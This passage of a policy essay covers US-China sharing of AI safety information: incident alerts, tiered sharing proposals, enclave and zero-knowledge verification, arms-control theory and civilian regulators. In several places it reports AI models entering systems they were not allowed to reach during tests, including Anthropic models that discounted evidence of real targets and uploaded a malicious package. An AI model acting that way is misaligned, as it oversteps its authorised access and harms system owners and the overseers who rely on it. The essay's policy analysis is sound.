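A case from June 2026 shows why the definition matters. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics, according to EconoTimes. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese health agency, a rule based on unauthorized entry would have required an alert, while one based on damage might not have. The entry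 rule fits the channel's purpose better, because the victim sees the break-in before it can know how much harm will follow. It would also produce more alerts, and American companies would have to let the US government tell China about embarrassing mistakes.

Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China lack shared criteria for sending a notice and a common understanding of how to respond to one. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the rivalry and accusations of AI theft. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with small exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.

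China may also object to an American definition. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina supports exchanges on incident reporting and evaluation methods, but says China would not accept risk frameworks that the United States defined alone. The secret threshold in the June order would therefore be a bad starting point, however well chosen, because China can't agree to a standard it isn't allowed to see. A plain description of events, such as "a model enters a government computer without permission", would avoid the problem.

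### Two proposals for choosing what to share

Researchers have tried to sort AI information by how safely governments can share it. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American institutes should give the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies. The proposal asks whether sharing would build trust, agreement or skills, whether a leak could advance dangerous capabilities or harm national security, and whether the information includes companies' sensitive property. The answers produce three tiers:

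- "No brainers", to share by default: standards for evaluation and risk management, definitions of AI incidents, testing software, and lessons about running an institute.
- A "gray area", to decide case by case: early research, forecasts, detailed test methods, and results that the institutes share after a model's release.
- "High trust" information, to keep from the network by default: detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, results before a model's release, access to unreleased models, and secrets such as weights.

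The network was designed for friendly governments, and China was not a founding member. Thurnherr worries mainly that information will leak from members to a competitor or criminal. Sharing it with China would give it to a competitor immediately, so much of the gray area would become riskier.

Thurnherr also puts detailed reports of cyber incidents in the most restricted tier. This only partly conflicts with the US-China channel for reporting AI incidents, because Thurnherr objects to details that would help someone steal a model and allows that institutes might share less detailed reports. The seven-field alert would reveal where a model had gone but very little about how its developer protects it.

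Sharing the "no brainers" does little harm, but they also contain fairly little information. China would learn nothing about any American model from a definition of an incident. That definition could still be the most valuable item on the list, because the channel can't work well without one. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and that the proposal will need frequent revision. Sharing can also waste scarce staff time, lead every institute to use the same flawed method, or make a bad strategy harder to abandon.

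Bucknall and colleagues, who include Thurnherr, ask whether a state's joint research with a rival would advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival more than the state itself, expose other national secrets, or give someone a chance to commit sabotage. They apply these questions to four areas of research and conclude that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

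Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a standard for reporting incidents. They mostly record what both sides already know, so they needn't reveal secrets. But countries can use standards to favor their own industries, and politics can make the result less scientific. Verification methods check a claim about a system, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. They rarely improve the system, but designing them may require detailed knowledge of the other side's chips, and a partner could hide a flaw in the method and later use it to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the method in public and paying people to find flaws.

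Joint evaluations are riskier because good tests of hacking or weapons skills contain sensitive knowledge. The paper suggests that rivals could work on safer subjects, such as a model's tendency to give false or biased answers. This would protect secrets but do less to reassure either government, since neither sees biased answers from the other's chatbot as a military threat.

The ratings are based on reasoning about each area rather than on the record of past projects, and the paper doesn't measure the benefits of cooperation. It does show that scientists in the two countries already work together a lot. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers. But those scientists chose their own subjects and mostly published the results, so their experience is weak evidence about how exchanges between security agencies would go.

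*The Closing Window* (2026) goes further, recommending that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centers are and update each other on the abilities of their internal models. This would help each country judge whether the other was close to building something catastrophic. It would also require sharing the kind of information about unreleased models that Thurnherr would withhold even from friendly governments.

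### Checking a result without seeing the data

A machine can sometimes confirm a result while hiding the information behind it, as the green and red lights did for nuclear warheads. In a classic cryptography puzzle, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. An agency and a developer could use the same idea to learn whether a model's score is above a threshold, without the developer revealing the score or the agency revealing the threshold.

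One way to do this is with a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its own memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues used one to test a private model on private questions. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The model's owner and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test.
2. The chip produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software in the enclave, and each side checks it against the software it approved.
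3. The owner sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases only the agreed result and shuts down.

The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers subjects such as cyberattacks, weapons and violent crime. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, encrypted the questions and graded the answers. Singapore's safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. The new test was a large step forward from a 2024 trial with the UK institute and Anthropic, which had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of data.

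Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review, while encryption adds less than 5 percent to the computing work. The larger weakness was the need to trust Google. The team couldn't open all of Google's code to inspection, but AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway. Google also supplied the cloud computers and the service that verified the enclave's fingerprint.

These compromises may be acceptable between an American company and a friendly auditor, but China would have much more reason to object. An enclave protects its users as long as the chip manufacturer and the cloud provider don't work together against them. In this test, both were American companies, which the US government might pressure or compel to help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the gap between today's commercial checks and ones that could withstand a state with physical access to the chips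 "remains substantial but is narrowing". It describes a proposal for both sides to run the checks on a neutral computer cluster that they both trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that avoids the need for trusted processors by fingerprinting the data that pass between a data center's AI cluster and the outside world.

Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of trusted chips. A developer first publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope containing the model's weights. It can then prove, without revealing the weights, that this model gave a particular answer. Producing these proofs takes a lot of computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a method called ZK-DeepSeek that takes less. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers.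 Multiplying a table of *a* rows and *n* columns by one of *n* rows and *b* columns normally takes *a* × *n* × *b* multiplications, but the number of conditions in the proof grows only with *an* + *nb*. If all three numbers are 1,000, that is about 2 million instead of 1 billion. Even so, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) concludes that such proofs take too much computation for models with tens of billions of weights, and the leading models are larger than that.

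Neither method prevents a rival from finding a threshold through repeated answers, because the answers themselves reveal it. The developer could also put a weaker model in the enclave or the envelope. For a released model, the rival could check for this by comparing the tested model's answers with the public product's. A company's internal model has no public version, so the rival would need other evidence that it had tested the right one.

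## Whether classification is the main obstacle

If the US government abolished its classification rules for AI, officials would still refuse to give China most of what the rules protect, because they would still see China as a rival. The rules matter more for information that officials might be willing to share, such as notice of an incident, because slow approvals and fear of punishment can hold it back.

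### Rivalry as the cause of secrecy

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states keep arming when a deal to stop would save both sides money. The usual answer is that each side fears the other will cheat. A state could ease that fear by letting inspectors in to prove its compliance, but the two political scientists argue that states refuse because inspectors also learn things that would help their own government in a war. A visit to check a base for banned weapons might show how to attack the base.

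Their model has two states. One could secretly arm, and the other can offer it concessions in return for restraint. A deal between them must meet two requirements:

- Transparency: the second state must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating doesn't pay.
- Security: the second state must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

The transparency requirement comes from a comparison of what a cheater expects to lose and to gain. Without the discount that the model applies to later payoffs, the condition is roughly:

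(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and *τ* is the chance that the other state detects a failed round. *G* is the gain from success, *k* is the cost of trying, and *S* is the value of the deal the cheater would forfeit. The cheater loses *S* even if it succeeds, because in the model everyone then sees the new weapon.

Suppose that *λ* is 10 percent, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. One round of cheating then brings an expected gain of 0.1 × 50 − 1, or 4. If the chance of detection is one in three, the cheater forfeits the deal with a probability of 0.4, for an expected loss of 0.4 × 10, which is also 4. At any higher chance of detection, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain. For a more powerful weapon, with a gain of 70, the break-even chance of detection is about 56 percent.

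The security requirement limits how intrusive inspections can be. If inspections with a 50 percent chance of detection are safe for the inspected state, but more intrusive ones would make that state too easy to attack, the two states could agree to limit the weapon worth 50 but not the one worth 70. Coe and Vaynman show that some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying.

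Iraq is their clearest example of the conflict between the two requirements. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed UN weapons inspectors although it had suspended its banned programs by 1996. The office that had hidden those programs also protected Saddam, so inspecting it would have shown his enemies how to reach him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

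Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because spies and newspapers could easily spot a battleship under construction. They didn't agree to limit aircraft. Factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, so a limit would have required inspectors, and Britain didn't want them to see how little war material it had. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that it could accept such low stocks only as long as other countries didn't know about them.

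In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realized it couldn't accept the same inspections at home. American negotiators later limited the most intrusive monitoring to one production site. They also devised a sensor that could recognize a banned missile leaving the site without revealing details of permitted ones. These changes helped make the 1987 treaty possible. Under that treaty, Soviet inspectors watched the Hercules plant in Utah.

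The Soviet side of that story fits the theory less well. Soviet leaders accepted inspections partly because they concluded that their military was hiding waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would hardly affect the balance of power. Some of the secrecy therefore came from a bureaucracy that was protecting itself and using the rivalry as an excuse. American agencies could have similar motives for hiding a poor test result.

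Coe and Vaynman chose their cases to cover different periods and weapons, so the cases can't show how often this conflict prevents a deal. Sometimes the two sides don't want one. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals must be open to a deal in principle before the technical problem of sharing information safely matters. Rivalry doesn't always prevent agreement, either. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, the uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

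### What the United States would share without classification

AI seems to be a hard case for this kind of deal. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so alike, and so widespread, that checking compliance with a limit would expose military and commercial secrets. An inspector of a general-purpose AI model might need to see its algorithms, training data and the plans for using it, whereas an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks and aircraft.

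But a state needs that much access only to prove that it is obeying a limit. The United States and China have not agreed to limit their AI models, and a warning about an escaped model requires no inspection. The table estimates what American officials would tell China if no classification rules existed:

| Information | Would they share it? | Main remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an incident | Often | Embarrassment, or exposing American surveillance |
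| General test methods | Probably | Some techniques also improve models |
| Score of a released model | Sometimes | Promises to the developer |
| Score of an unreleased model | Rarely | It shows how far ahead the United States is |
| Secret test tasks | No | Attackers could use them |
| Details of military use | Rarely | They reveal how commanders make decisions |
| Weights of a leading closed model | No | China would have the model |

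Existing practice supports some of these judgments. The weights of private models are generally unclassified already, yet the leading American developers don't give the weights of their best models to China. Officials also stopped CAISI's public reports in June 2026, with no public sign that they had classified them.

Classification probably has its largest independent effect on incident notices and test methods. An official who wants to send a notice may need another agency's consent, and officials who classify too much rarely face consequences. The president could remove this obstacle with a standing order, so if it lasted for years, it would increasingly look like a policy choice. Classification would still delay the first few notices, which might matter most.

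### When protecting secrets leads states to share more

Rules that protect secrets can also increase disclosure. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson study the "disclosure dilemma", in which a government would benefit from revealing information that others could use to harm it. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves. Serbian leaders learned what to hide from the photographs, and people returned to the sites to destroy the evidence.

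A government can leave out the sensitive details, but then others have less reason to believe it. Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* describes this problem in the case of American officials who accused Russia of unreported nuclear tests. Supporting the claim with evidence might expose their sources, so they had to weigh that danger against the risk of not being believed.

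As a third option, Carnegie and Carson propose giving the evidence in confidence to an international organization, which checks it and publishes only its conclusion. The tribunal for war crimes in Yugoslavia set up such procedures, and American intelligence then helped it indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organizations have some process for handling confidential information.

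*Nuclear Proliferation* (2020), a chapter of the book, tests the idea on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It uses newly collected data on the intelligence that states disclosed to the agency and analyzes every case of nuclear proliferation. It finds that states shared more intelligence when the agency became better at protecting it, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

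The end of the Cold War might explain part of this change, since it made many kinds of cooperation easier. Carnegie and Carson discuss that possibility in the book. The agency might also have improved its security because states had already decided to share more, rather than the reverse.

The IAEA also needs confidentiality to learn about a state's own nuclear program. Its inspection agreements with 180 countries all include provisions to protect the country's information, and the Carnegie Endowment argues that governments wouldn't open their programs without them. These provisions can frustrate powerful outsiders, as in August 2015, when the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, told members of the US Congress that he couldn't show them the details of a verification arrangement with Iran.

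A body that relies on secret evidence is harder to hold to account. States can also choose which of their rivals' violations to report. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes a warning of "great potential for misuse" unless the IAEA's board sets rules for such intelligence. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) complains that specialists had spent a decade changing the inspection system without explaining the changes even to member states. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both intelligence agencies and inspectors but considers it critical to checking arms control agreements.

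The IAEA finding applies only partly to the United States and China. Carnegie and Carson studied intelligence that governments gave to an international body about other states' violations. If the United States told China how well an American model could hack, China itself would be the country most likely to exploit the information, so better protection of shared secrets in Beijing wouldn't help. Better protection would help when the two governments share details of an unpatched software flaw, which both want to keep from criminals. It might also encourage them to share intelligence about a criminal group using AI against both countries.

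A neutral organization could receive secret test results from both countries and publish only a verdict. Coe and Vaynman agree that such a monitor could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security. But each side would have to trust that the monitor would report the other's violations and that the other's spies couldn't infiltrate it. China would have good reason to worry about infiltration, because the CIA used inspection teams in Iraq to spy.

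### Should the government protect AI like a weapon?

Some experts think the United States keeps too few AI secrets. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that leading AI companies resemble private nuclear facilities but protect themselves like ordinary technology firms. He cites a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found that an attacker could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000. The report also describes an attack that revealed a small model's design through its hardware's power use.

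Arnold would apply different rules according to a model's risk:

- Low risk: little or no regulation.
- Intermediate risk: compulsory safety tests and disclosure, with secrecy for the weights and new algorithms.
- High risk: audited data centers, security clearances for staff, and a new classification system that makes the models and the methods for building them state secrets.

Officials would sort models by features such as how well they plan and how much they can do on their own. Arnold proposes this even though he has written books criticizing excessive government secrecy. He supports rules that would make companies disclose their safety tests but thinks that disclosure can't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model.

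Arnold's plan would greatly strengthen the argument that secrecy blocks transparency. At present, a company can usually discuss a model it built with its own money because the government doesn't own or control the information. Under Arnold's plan, a model could become a state secret because of what it can do, no matter who built it. A company might then need permission to publish the safety reports that foreign governments now read for free.

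The main argument against more secrecy is that a rival will imagine the worst about what it can't see. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, makes this argument in a collection she wrote with colleagues. She notes that the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions from 1945 to 1962, and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The problem could be worse with AI, because a government can't count models from a satellite. She recommends moderate openness, such as published evaluations and rough information about computing power, which would let other governments follow progress without seeing how a model works.

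Iraq supports Kreps's argument, since American officials with incomplete information concluded that it had weapons that didn't exist. But Kreps acknowledges a weakness in her proposal, which is that a state that opens up when its rival doesn't may lose an advantage and learn nothing in return.

More information can also increase fear. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson's study of nuclear proliferation, argues that publicizing violations can weaken international rules by revealing how common cheating is and making the cheater look more threatening to other states. China might similarly respond to detailed evidence of American hacking models by speeding up development of its own.

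Arnold and Kreps disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly concerned with different information. Arnold wants to stop China from stealing weights and training methods, and a government can guard those closely while publishing test scores and incident reports. Their aims would conflict if a classification guide were worded so broadly that it also hid the evaluations Kreps wants governments to see.

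Karl Mueller of RAND writes in the same collection that a state can't fully protect its AI industry and also reassure its rivals by leaving that industry vulnerable. But he identifies measures that improve security without frightening anyone, such as getting better at tracing cyberattacks. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what its AI could do in a war. Following that advice wouldn't require revealing any secrets, though AI companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate when they are raising money.

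### What companies already disclose

A rival can learn a lot about American AI without help from the US government. Developers publish safety reports with their major models, and foreign evaluators with access to a released model can test it themselves. The reports can also reveal things developers may not intend. In his chapter of the collection, Miles Brundage observes that outside testers usually get a few days or weeks with a model, according to these reports, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that competition was making American companies hurry.

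Companies have also disclosed serious incidents. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that the environment was simulated, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

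A Chinese reader of that assessment could learn what kind of mistake connected the models to the internet, how they behaved and what the developer thought had gone wrong. That is more than the seven-field incident alert would contain. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered other companies' systems during tests.

Public reports are a poor substitute for an alert because they usually appear long after the victim needs help. The company also decides what to include, and it has commercial reasons to play down a fault. It may not know that its model caused an intrusion.

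Vaynman and Volpe assumed in 2025 that breakthroughs would remain fairly visible because private companies were making them and wanted publicity. They cited Anthropic's announcement in November 2024 that it had put its Claude model in a top secret environment to help a US nuclear agency evaluate risks. The example only partly supports their assumption, because the announcement revealed that the test existed, but a foreign government would care more about the results.

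Some information is available only from governments:

- results of secret tests that use real weaknesses in government networks
- how armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI
- what spies have learned about foreign laboratories
- whether a government ordered a particular operation

In a crisis, the most important thing to disclose may be whether the government was involved. If an American model breaks into a Chinese network, Anthropic or OpenAI can explain how it escaped from a test, but neither can promise that the NSA had nothing to do with it. The US government can deny involvement without revealing anything technical, but China would find it hard to decide whether to believe the denial. The company's account could help if it included records that Chinese engineers could compare with their own, so company and government disclosures would be more useful together.

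### Collecting information through a civilian regulator

If secrecy comes from defense and intelligence channels, a civilian regulator seems an obvious way to avoid it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals from members of Congress, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

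A civilian regulator would have some advantages. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous at civilian sites with few other secrets nearby. An evaluator who tests a commercial model in an ordinary office has fewer secrets to protect than one who tests it alongside NSA hacking tools. The regulator's staff could also write their reports for the public, so nobody would have to remove secrets later. And if the law required companies to cooperate, the government would have less need to persuade them by promising secrecy.

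Having a civilian agency collect the information makes secrecy less automatic, but officials can still keep it secret. CAISI was a civilian agency in the Commerce Department when the White House stopped its reports. A new regulator in the same department could receive the same instruction, unless Congress required it to publish. Officials could also classify the regulator's evaluations if they met the usual conditions, since the government would have produced them.

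Confidentiality rules could be a larger obstacle than classification. The Trade Secrets Act would apply to a civilian regulator's staff too, and an evaluator inside a company would see training methods, customer lists and plans for unreleased models. If a new law promised to keep all of this confidential, the regulator might need the developer's consent to tell China what it had learned about a dangerous model.

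Congress could write a narrower rule that protects weights, training methods and customer names but lets the regulator share incident notices and general findings with foreign governments. Developers would probably object to giving a Chinese agency even general findings about their models. They might accept an exception for incidents more readily, particularly if a company's model had broken into a foreign network and the company wanted the victim to know it was an accident.

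Even with a well-designed regulator, defense agencies would still hold the most sensitive knowledge. The regulator couldn't describe how the armed forces use AI, and it would need the NSA's help to test whether a model could defeat the government's best defenses. If it used the NSA's secret tasks, some of its results could become classified. It could publish more of its work by running separate unclassified tests, as CAISI did with OpenAI's o1 model.
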